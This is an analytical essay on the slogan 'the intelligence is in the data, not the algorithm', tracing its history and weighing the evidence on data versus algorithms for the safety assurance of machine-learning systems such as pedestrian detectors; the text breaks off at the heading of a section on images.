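# "The intelligence is in the data, not the algorithm": the claim, the evidence, and what it means for assuring machine-learning systems

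## What does the claim say, and what does it mean to assure a system?

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a procedure that fits a program to them, instead of writing out the program's rules. A common saying in the field, "The intelligence is in the data, not the algorithm", means roughly that a trained system's abilities come from the examples and that fitting procedures are nearly interchangeable. The saying matters outside the field because machine learning is now used in cars, aircraft and hospitals, where somebody has to show that a system is safe before other people rely on it. If the saying is right, that person should presumably spend more time on the examples than on the code.

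*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. Engineers call the process of justifying that belief assurance. It usually produces an assurance case, a structured document that links claims about the system to the evidence for them. An assurance case whose top claim is that the system is safe is also called a safety case.

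### A pedestrian detector

One example is a car with a forward-facing camera and an automatic emergency brake. A detector takes in each camera frame and outputs a rectangle, or bounding box, around each pedestrian, with a confidence score. Other software then decides whether to brake. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built such a system in a driving simulator and published it with a complete safety case for the detector. Their detector uses YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an established design in which one neural network processes each image once. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes, a confidence score for each box and the class of the object inside. A last step discards boxes that overlap so heavily that they probably mark the same object.

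A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. The fixed structure of the chain (how many layers, what connects to what) is the architecture. The network outputs meaningless boxes when its parameters are random. Training sets the parameters, and the architecture plus its learned parameters is the model.

Training needs data, in this case images with the correct boxes marked on them. It also needs an objective, or loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer, and an optimiser, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce that error. Engineers also choose settings, such as how long training runs. The term "learning algorithm" covers the architecture, objective, optimiser, settings and the code that runs them, but not the data.

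Safety engineers often use "algorithm" to mean the trained model, as the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, does in its guidance on autonomous systems. One data scientist interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) called it "a misconception when people talk about the algorithm that does this or that". In the slogan, the word has to mean the learning algorithm, because otherwise the slogan would deny that a trained model's abilities are in the model.

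Learning from examples that come with correct answers is supervised learning. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write the training data as n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and assume that some unknown function f produced each y from its x. The aim is to learn a function h that approximates f. If θ stands for the parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example, training looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

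minimise over θ:  (1/n) × [ ℓ(h(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

| Part of the formula | In the detector | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ … xₙ | the images | data |
| y₁ … yₙ | the correct boxes | data |
| h | the network architecture | learning algorithm |
| ℓ | the penalty for missing or misplaced boxes | learning algorithm |
| "minimise" | the optimiser, including where it starts and stops | learning algorithm |
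| θ | the learned parameters | the result of both |

The formula covers only the n training images, but the detector needs to work on new drives too, which is the problem of generalisation. A single high-definition frame holds over six million numbers, as Paterson and colleagues point out, so frames from a new drive will practically never be among the n. Engineers estimate how well a model generalises by testing it on examples held back from training.

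The algorithm side of the table also includes part of what the system is supposed to do. ℓ and the score engineers use to choose among trained models determine whether a missed pedestrian counts as ten times worse than braking for a shadow, or a thousand times. Borg and colleagues report as one of their main lessons that the function they used to choose a model encoded essential trade-offs, so the project team had to agree on it.

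Reinforcement learning trains a policy without a list of correct answers. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation. It acts in an environment, which can be the world or a simulator. A reward function scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. For example, a braking policy might learn in a simulator that gives points for progress and deducts them for collisions. Its training data comes from its own actions rather than a fixed set of examples, so a policy that always brakes early produces no data about braking late.

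### How engineers assure ordinary software

Conventional safety engineering starts from hazards, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. In one established method, HAZOP, analysts ask what might happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. If the emergency brake's output is absent, the car hits someone. If it is wrong, the car may brake hard on a motorway with a lorry behind it. Engineers change the design to remove such hazards or make them less likely. From this work they derive requirements, which describe what the system must bring about in the world, given stated assumptions about its surroundings. Specifications describe how the system will do it, and programmers turn these into code.

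Suppose the braking decision is ordinary code. The requirement is that the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path. The specification is to divide the distance to the pedestrian by the closing speed and command full braking when the result drops below, say, 1.5 seconds. The code is a division and an if-statement. A reviewer can trace the if-statement back to the specification, the requirement and the hazard. Civil aviation deliberately makes this tracing easy. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, describe how engineers break high-level requirements ("what") down into low-level ones ("how"), often in pseudo-code or formulae, to leave the programmer as little as possible to interpret.

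Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into several tasks. The first is to validate the requirements by showing that a system that met them would be safe. The next two are intent, or checking that the specifications match the requirements, and correctness, or checking that the code matches the specifications. The last is innocuity, or checking that any code that does not derive from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. Such code can come from a software library, as in their example of a project that needed a few trigonometric functions but installed the whole package.

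Tests support this chain. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, explains that for the most critical aviation software, the DO-178C guidelines call for tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition inside a decision, takes each possible outcome. For the if-statement, this means at least one test in which the car brakes and one in which it does not. The measure is informative because ordinary software does different things on different branches. A branch that no requirement-based test reaches indicates a missing test or code that nobody asked for. Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft and cars need, so assurance also depends heavily on people understanding the code.

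*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) works through the first steps for a detector that takes the place of the if-statement. The system-level requirement is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. So far the chain holds, and engineers can test the model on images where they know the correct box.

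The next link would be a specification of how to find a pedestrian in six million numbers. Nobody knows how to write one, which is why engineers use machine learning. The University of York's *The importance of intent* presents working without such a specification as an advantage of the technique, since engineers can often collect examples of behaviour that they cannot precisely describe. Goodloe sees the missing specification as the central difficulty, and asks what exactly would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, given many gigabytes of bird pictures.

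An engineer can learn little about what a machine-learning system will do by reading its code. Lennon and Ashmore (2017), in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*, observe that engineers could train the same generic neural-network software to perform two very different functions. A pedestrian detector and a tumour detector could use the same code to multiply and add, and differ only in their parameters. An engineer can trace every line of that code to a requirement like "multiply these matrices correctly" without learning whether a car that uses the pedestrian detector will brake for a child.

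Test coverage loses its meaning for the same reason. Nearly every line of the network code runs on every image, so a handful of images covers it. A common substitute is to choose test images that between them activate every neuron in the network. Goodloe judges this to be not difficult and "not very meaningful either". A reviewer also cannot match each parameter to a requirement, because a single parameter typically affects the output on all sorts of images. The correctness check then has no detailed specification to compare the model with, and the innocuity check cannot separate the parts that implement a requirement from those that don't.

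### Four claims in one slogan

If the behaviour isn't in the code, it is tempting to conclude that it must be in the data. But "in the data" can mean several things, and people use the slogan to make at least four different claims:

1. Better data improves performance more than better algorithms do.
2. The data determines how the trained model behaves.
3. The data does the work that a specification or a program does in ordinary software.
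4. Assurance should therefore concentrate on the data.

The claim about performance is mostly advice on where to put effort. Fortune (2022) reported a version of it from Andrew Ng, a leading advocate of "data-centric AI". Open-source repositories let companies that would struggle to hire top computer scientists use the same code as Google or NASA, so in Ng's view data is the real difference between firms that succeed with AI and firms that don't.

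The claim that the data determines behaviour is a causal one. Banks and Ashmore illustrate it with a fictional drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground. A neural network takes in acceleration, height and airspeed, and classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. No written rule defines "landed"; the network learns the category from recorded landings. Banks and Ashmore first say that behaviour comes from the training data in combination with the learning algorithm and the network's structure. A little later they drop this qualification and make the second, third and fourth claims together. Because the training data "determines the algorithm's behaviour", they treat it as an abstract form of the low-level requirements and conclude that its assurance is "paramount".

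They set the learning algorithm aside because engineers can write requirements for its code and verify in the ordinary way that it meets them. This can show that the training code calculates correctly, but not which of the many functions that fit the data the training will produce.

The third claim has two versions. The first is that the data replaces the specification. Paterson and colleagues describe machine learning as typically "replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets". The second is that the data replaces the program. Goodloe writes that "the data is the algorithm", and *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* quotes a milder comparison by Breck and colleagues, who compare training to compiling a program whose source is both code and training data.

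Both comparisons overstate the role of the data. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of its source on every input, whereas training only reduces the average loss over n examples. People can read a specification, but the Safety Critical Systems Club says that training data encodes requirements only implicitly, so stakeholders and developers cannot review them directly. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence laboratory, says only that training data "partially expresses requirements". For example, a thousand pictures of people walking across a road do not settle whether someone in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian.

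The fourth claim is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the claim about performance, as Ng's own argument shows. If every firm uses the same algorithms, then algorithms cannot explain why one firm does better than another, but a flaw in the shared code can still injure people in every firm's cars. Performance figures are also usually averages, while assurance is about rare failures. If more images raise the share of pedestrians that the detector finds from 95% to 98%, the money spent on them was probably worthwhile, but nobody has yet learned which 2% the detector still misses, or why.

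Even if the data does determine behaviour, engineers would still need to be able to tell from the data what that behaviour will be. The digits of a large number, for example, determine its prime factors, but nobody can see the factors by reading the digits. Engineers would also need to know that the behaviour doesn't change much when someone swaps the architecture or the optimiser.

Treating the data as a specification isn't enough to assure a system either. Even when ordinary software has an excellent specification, somebody still has to validate the requirements behind it, compare the implementation with it and look for anything harmful that the implementation adds. A machine-learning system would still need those checks if its data served as the specification.

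People who accept the comparison draw quite different conclusions from it. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, say that data encodes the requirements and infer that any assurance argument must explicitly consider data, which is a much weaker demand than concentrating on it. Goodloe, who puts the slogan most strongly, takes it as the reason assurance is so hard, and advises engineers to focus on systems for which they can write precise specifications, such as aircraft collision avoidance. Banks and Ashmore come close to advising the opposite, saying that machine learning is arguably inappropriate for safety-related work if engineers can specify the exact behaviour.

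So the recommendation needs its own premises. The data would have to specify nearly all the behaviour people want, and examining the data would have to reveal its faults. The learning algorithm would have to turn good data into a good model reliably. Everything else that can fail, from the camera to the braking code, would have to be minor or already under control. These premises are mostly empirical and could hold for one system but not another. Reinforcement learning poses an earlier problem, because there is no data set to focus on until the policy starts to act.

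## Where did the claim come from?

Nobody seems to know who first wrote "The intelligence is in the data, not the algorithm", but the idea behind it can be traced. In *Data For Machine Learning*, a lecture from an online course, Ng repeated a similar "saying" in the field, that the winner is often whoever has the most data rather than whoever has the best algorithm. Ng explained that the saying grew out of one influential study, a Microsoft experiment on words that people mix up, and the many similar results that followed it.

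### A billion words of training text

Banko and Brill wanted to build a better grammar checker (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). Working on the learning algorithms looked expensive, so they first tried giving existing algorithms far more text. The task was to choose between confusable words, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than", from the surrounding words. Nobody had to label the examples, because any well-edited text already contains the correct answers.

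Earlier researchers had trained on at most about a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that were not used in training. They trained four algorithms on larger and larger portions of the text. Three used a window of words around the gap. The fourth, a "memory-based" learner, used only the word before and the word after, and picked the candidate that had appeared most often between them in training. Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

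The ranking of the algorithms changed as the training data grew. In a companion paper that compared five learners, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill reported that the memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. They also found that the worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best learner trained on one million.

The 20-million-word result supports the saying, but the change in ranking counts against it. The choice of algorithm still mattered at a billion words, and a team that chose based on results at a million words could have chosen badly. The memory-based learner probably fell behind because it uses only two neighbouring words, however much text it is trained on.

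Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes that the winnow algorithm still made after training on the full billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that was missing from the training text, so more text might have helped. More text would not have fixed another 42%, because the features that the algorithm used were not enough to settle the answer.

Banko and Brill also measured how often one learner was right when another was wrong. The figure fell from 26% with a million words of data to 16% with a billion, so the extra data made the learners behave more alike. But 16% is still a lot of disagreement if you need to know which mistakes a system will make.

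They themselves suggested only that researchers reconsider how they divide time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text, and they warned that very few problems come with a billion words of free labelled data.

### How it became a rule of thumb

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, put the point more bluntly in a 2006 talk: "Worry about the data first before you worry about the algorithm" (quoted in Linden, 2006, *The advantages of big data and big clusters*). Later in the talk, he said Google had also done well in competitions where everyone got the same data, which having more data couldn't explain. He credited Google's larger number of machines, which let its engineers test an idea in two hours when a rival needed two days.

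The best-known anecdote comes from a 2008 blog post by Anand Rajaraman, who taught data mining at Stanford. A business site reprinted the post as *#FlashbackFriday* (2019). Rajaraman's students were competing for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how nearly half a million people would rate films. One team wrote a sophisticated algorithm. Another used a simple one but added film genres from the Internet Movie Database, and did much better. Rajaraman concluded that adding independent data usually beats designing better algorithms. He said the same of Google's search engine, arguing that its real advance was to use the links between web pages as well as the text on them.

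"More data" means something different here. Banko and Brill added more examples of the same kind, while the students added a new kind of information about each example. The Google case is even further from the original experiment, because somebody had to realise that a link to a page works as a vote for it, and one could just as well call that insight a better algorithm.

The anecdote also looks weaker in hindsight. Amatriain (2015), in *In Machine Learning, What is Better*, pointed out that Rajaraman's students did not win, and that the winning entry relied heavily on a mathematical technique that Rajaraman had dismissed as not worth the trouble. Other contestants found that such film information added little or nothing once they had optimised their algorithms. The extra data may therefore have helped mainly because the students' algorithm was simple.

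The most influential statement of the idea is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by three Google researchers (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). The paper argues that, in language processing, a simple model with plenty of data invariably beats a more elaborate one with less. One of its examples is software that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and well with millions.

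"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", by Halevy and colleagues, claims that data can replace a program or a specification, as well as improve performance. Early translation software relied on elaborate hand-written rules. By 2009 it consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and its builders added general rules, such as those for dates, only where they worked better than memorising. The article argues that memorising works because people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering every case that matters.

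The article was arguing, though, against people who wrote rules and grammars by hand. It makes a strong case against that approach, but it doesn't show that one learning algorithm is as good as another. It even recommends models that keep the detail of the data over models that summarise it with a fixed number of parameters. The coverage argument is also weakest for the cases that safety engineers worry about most, since a rare accident may have no near match among a billion ordinary examples.

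Norvig had already disowned a stronger version of the claim. In 2008 the *Wired* article "The End of Theory" quoted Norvig as saying, "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replied, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." Norvig's point had been that a computer can often learn a model from data faster than a person can derive one by thinking. The model still needs assumptions. A spelling corrector learned from data, for example, assumes that people are more likely to make small errors than large ones. Norvig also retold an old joke about a student who wires a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play a game. The random wiring still builds in preconceptions, but the student doesn't know what they are.

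Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued both sides in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (2012), which has one section headed "More data beats a cleverer algorithm" and another headed "Data alone is not enough". Suppose, as in the second section, that a function takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer, and you have a million examples. You haven't seen the answers for the other 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ combinations of inputs, which number more than 10³⁰. Without some further assumption, no method of predicting those answers beats flipping a coin. The learning algorithm supplies that assumption by favoring some functions over others that fit the data equally well, a preference researchers call its inductive bias.

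Domingos also explained why cleverer algorithms often gain so little. Nearly all of them work by giving similar answers to nearby examples, and they differ mainly in how they measure nearness. Two algorithms can draw very different boundaries between pedestrians and everything else, yet make the same predictions wherever there are plenty of training examples. Most test examples fall there too, so the two get similar average scores. But this gives no reason to expect the same predictions where training examples are sparse.

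Whether more data helps depends on why a model makes mistakes. Amatriain, a former research director at Netflix, distinguished two reasons. A model that is too flexible for the number of training examples fits accidental patterns, and more examples correct this. Banko and Brill's models were of this type, with roughly one feature for every word in the vocabulary. A model that is too simple to represent the real pattern stays wrong however many examples are added. Amatriain showed that more examples did not improve one production system at Netflix.

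Domingos gives an artificial example of both effects. He compared a rule learner with naive Bayes, a simpler method, on data whose correct answers came from a set of if-then rules that naive Bayes cannot represent. Naive Bayes was more accurate with up to 1,000 examples, but it levelled off at around 70%. In a case like this, the choice of algorithm matters more as the data grows.

### Six breakthroughs and their dates

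The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made a historical argument in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short answer to the website Edge's question about the most interesting recent scientific news. He took six famous advances in AI and compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time of each advance. Quanto (2016), an article of the same title, brought the comparison to a wider audience of data scientists.

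| Advance | Algorithm, and its age in years | Dataset, and its age in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition, 1994 | hidden Markov model, 10 | *Wall Street Journal* and other texts, 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | statistical translation, 17 | text from the web and news, 0 |
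| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | mixture of experts, 20 | Wikipedia and other texts, 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 |

The algorithms were about eighteen years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross inferred that a lack of datasets might have held the field back, and that the right algorithms had often been published before the datasets were available.

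Six cases picked by the person making the argument are not much evidence, particularly when all six are successes. A fair test would also count the large datasets that led to nothing. The dates are a bigger problem. In five of the six cases, the system used what Wissner-Gross calls "a variant" of the old algorithm, but he measures the lag from the original version. GoogLeNet's architecture was new in 2014, so dating the variant would cut that lag from 25 years to zero. He dates Watson's texts by their latest update, although Wikipedia was by then ten years old. If algorithms are dated by their first version and datasets by their last, algorithms will look old and datasets new, whatever held the field back.

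Better methods may also lead to new datasets, since people often build a dataset once methods are nearly good enough to use it. Researchers created the Arcade Learning Environment to test existing learning algorithms. It is also more a collection of over fifty games than a dataset, and the policy produced its own data by playing them. ImageNet fits the argument better, because neural networks took over its annual competition only two years after it began.

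Computing power was also growing over the same years, and *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) credits it for seventy years of progress in AI. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods that can use ever more computing power then overtake them. He singled out two such methods, search and learning. The essay attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive search on special hardware and says that learning did not play a big role, so a database of grandmaster games is unlikely to have been the bottleneck.

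Sutton and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* both argue against hand-built knowledge, but they make different points. Sutton treats large training sets as one way to put computation to use. In the board game Go, programs learned by playing against themselves, so the data came from computation and from the algorithm that generated the games. Sutton's general methods are also algorithms. Modern vision networks still have convolution built in, which means they apply the same small filter at every position in an image.

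Wissner-Gross's essay also suggests that making AI "friendly" might be simpler if people worked on the friendliness of datasets instead of algorithms. This is an early form of the advice to concentrate assurance on data. The only support for it is the table of dates. Even if the availability of datasets did limit progress, that would not show that anyone can tell from a dataset whether the resulting system is safe.

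### From "more" to "nothing else"

Up to this point the advice was mostly to get more data. Ng's 2021 campaign for "data-centric AI" shifted the advice to getting better data, partly because only a few companies have enormous amounts of data or can afford to acquire them (Fortune, 2021). The usual practice was to hold the data fixed and keep improving the model. *Andrew Ng Launches A Campaign For Data-Centric AI* (2021) describes Ng's proposal to hold the code fixed and keep improving the data instead, above all by making the labels consistent.

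Ng's standard example was a system that inspects steel for defects. According to *The Data-Centric AI Paradigm*, it started at around 76% accuracy, and a team that worked on the model achieved essentially no improvement. In a talk published by the data-labelling company Scale, Ng said that working on the data had given better results faster, both there and in other inspection projects. His explanation was that models had matured, which had been much less true four or five years earlier. That makes it a temporary claim about where the next improvement will come from. Ng's own newsletter, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, says that engineers build AI systems from both code and data, and an MIT course, *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, tells students to improve both. Researchers have since measured how much each contributes.

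James Betker, who had been training generative models at OpenAI for almost a year, went much further. Generative models produce new images or text that resemble their training data. Betker (2023) reported in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* that models trained on the same dataset for long enough all seemed to end up behaving the same way. Two quite different architectures would produce the same images, as would two different methods of generating them. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its architecture, settings or optimiser.

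This is the plainest statement of the causal claim, and Betker's evidence for it is personal experience. The post is a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements. Someone who has watched many training runs is worth listening to, but similar-looking images can't show that two models also behave alike on unusual inputs. Showing that takes a controlled experiment.

The claim also has conditions, despite the words "nothing else". Betker was describing models with enough parameters and training time, both of which engineers choose. A detector that has to run on a car's computer may not have enough of either. Betker's list of things that don't matter also leaves out the objective. A generative model's objective rewards it for imitating the dataset, so it's not very surprising that successful models resemble the dataset and therefore each other. Changing the penalty for missed pedestrians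 can produce a different pedestrian detector from the same images.

### The slogan reaches safety engineering

Programmers were using the phrase "data is the algorithm" long before it appeared in work on assurance. Grigorik (2011), in *Intuition & Data-Driven Machine Learning*, presented it as what you get if you push Banko and Brill's finding "to an extreme". Goodloe used nearly the same words at NASA in 2022, but to explain why assurance is so hard.

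Goodloe offers no experiment to support the claim, and the same paper describes how the optimiser and the settings shape the parameters, so the phrase is best read as shorthand for the missing specification. This is a particular problem for testing, because a tester can check the detector against labelled images, but nothing defines the right answer for the rest. Engineers can still write down a few general properties, such as that a tiny change to an image should not change the answer. Goodloe notes that researchers keep verifying the same properties because so few others are available.

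Goodloe's proposed solution relies on the slogan being close to literally true. It uses topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics for finding stable features, such as clusters and holes, in the shape of a large cloud of data points and separating them from noise. If the data is the algorithm, Goodloe reasons, a trained model should conform to these features, and engineers could check the model against them as the missing specification. Goodloe calls this basic research, but also the best current hope for getting a usable specification from a large dataset.

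However, a stable feature of the data may only reflect how someone collected it. For a simpler pattern than those topologists study, suppose that every pedestrian in the training images is standing. All the pedestrians in the data are then taller than they are wide, and a detector that fits this pattern perfectly may miss a person who has fallen in the road.

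## How much do data and algorithms each add to performance?

The slogan's first claim is that better data improves performance more than better algorithms do. The Netflix and steel-inspection stories can't settle this, because each describes one project in which one approach happened to work. A fair test changes the data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and then does the reverse. Researchers have mostly run such tests on language models, since anyone can download large collections of web text and the code for several architectures.

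A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss falls as it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. Developers then measure validation loss, which is the loss on text held back from training, and test the model on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions.

### How much algorithms have added

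Researchers compare different improvements by converting them into equivalent increases in computing power. If an old method needs 1,000 units of computation to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 250, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old method needs four times as much computation to reach the same loss. The gain can vary with scale. If the old method needs 100,000 units to reach a lower loss and the new one needs 10,000, the gain is 10.

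Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this from hundreds of published models, which left open where the gain had come from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for it by experiment. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, and measured how much more computation the models needed when modern components were replaced with older ones. Most single changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. Switching between common schedules for adjusting the optimiser's step size made almost no difference.

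The transformer itself made a much bigger difference. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and must compress what it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target loss and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows, so a small experiment can badly understate an architecture's advantage at larger scale.

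The other large gain came from a better way to divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. A 2020 rule favoured bigger models, and the 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, was to increase model size and text equally. Gundlach and colleagues count this as algorithmic progress, although in practice the advice was to use more data.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOPs), their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early transformers and a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360, a factor of 6.5 below the original 22,000.

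The figure of 352 is much less certain than the small gains. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude of computation. Over that range, a small error in the slope of either trend line would change the result considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test different datasets, and they list data selection among the possible explanations for the missing factor of 6.5.

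### How much data has added

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now argues that many gains once credited to algorithms came from better data. He draws on Beren Millidge, who objects in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* to using "algorithmic progress" for all gains that more computation doesn't explain. One of Ho's examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. This example could support either side, since the outputs are data but somebody had to invent the technique of learning from them.

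Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both data and algorithms in one experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text, or corpus, then trained models from scratch on the different combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first corpus, OpenWebText, contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, drew on far more of the web and used much more sophisticated filtering. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

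With 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes gave 3.7. This is the most direct support for the slogan's first claim, at least for these years. It is consistent with the LSTM result because the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which were already standard by 2019.

The recipe and corpus gains seem to overlap quite a lot. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han found that the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, but they used only one training run for each combination.

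How the datasets rank depends heavily on the test. The Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han think its specialised text helped little with general multiple-choice questions in English, and they expect that very different data would have done well on a coding benchmark. They also suspect that data quality matters less for larger models. They point out that many model innovations don't appear in their figures because those innovations mainly stopped very large training runs from breaking down.

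*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. It estimated how their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, depended on training computation, release period and developer. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", explained between 14% and 34% of the differences in scores, depending on which models were included. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as small developers did. Within one company, efficiency varied by a factor of about 41 between its better and worse models.

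Computation accounted for 80% to 90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models. The top model's computation grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field added a factor of 7.5. Methods mattered much more for lower-scoring models. The computation major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

The decomposition by Mertens and colleagues can't separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, or show that scale matters more than both, because data falls into more than one of its categories. They calculate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with more "scale" has often seen more data. They also list high-quality datasets among the possible ingredients of a firm's "secret sauce". The decomposition is still very informative about whether small firms can catch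 up.

### What a given loss is worth

Betker claimed that models trained on the same dataset end up behaving alike, whatever their architecture, but published no measurements. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this in more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models saved during training. It compared each checkpoint's loss on general text with its loss on test questions. Loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answer.

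As a model trains, both losses fall, and its checkpoints trace out a curve. The curves follow what physicists and statisticians call a shifted power law:

test loss ≈ K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model could reach on the general text and on the test questions, given its pretraining data. The researchers fit K and κ to the checkpoints. If changing the architecture leaves the model on the same curve, a given validation loss still corresponds to the same loss on the test questions. If the model moves to a new curve, the change has affected how well its learning transfers.

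Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a "state-space" model that works quite differently, each with about 420 million parameters. They used three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages; C4, a more general web corpus; and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. Changing the corpus shifted the curve a lot. Changing the architecture hardly moved it, and neither did changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once, or ordinary optimiser settings. The average losses after about eight billion tokens show the pattern:

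| Pretraining data | Architecture | Validation loss | Test-question loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile have the lowest validation loss but do much worse on the questions than the FineWeb-Edu models. An engineer who compared only validation losses would pick the wrong corpus. The difference between architectures is at most 0.16, compared with roughly 0.6 to 0.9 between FineWeb-Edu and the other corpora.

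Those figures are averages, and the architectures agree less closely on single tests. On one set of easy science questions, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27, and the Llama model trained on the same corpus had a loss of 5.73. That gap is about as large as the one between some of the corpora on the same questions.

The claim that optimiser settings don't matter also applies only to algorithms that succeed in fitting the data. Models trained with Adam, one of the two optimisers tried, generally failed to converge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left them out. Some models by other developers lay off the expected curves, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warned that a new optimisation strategy might break the pattern.

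*Nexus* (2026) describes a modified optimiser that apparently reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as the standard one but does better on later tasks. Its tests included models with up to three billion parameters and kept the other settings the same. So the claim that "the data determines the curve" holds for the algorithms most developers used up to 2025, but it isn't a general law of learning.

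### The same pattern in images

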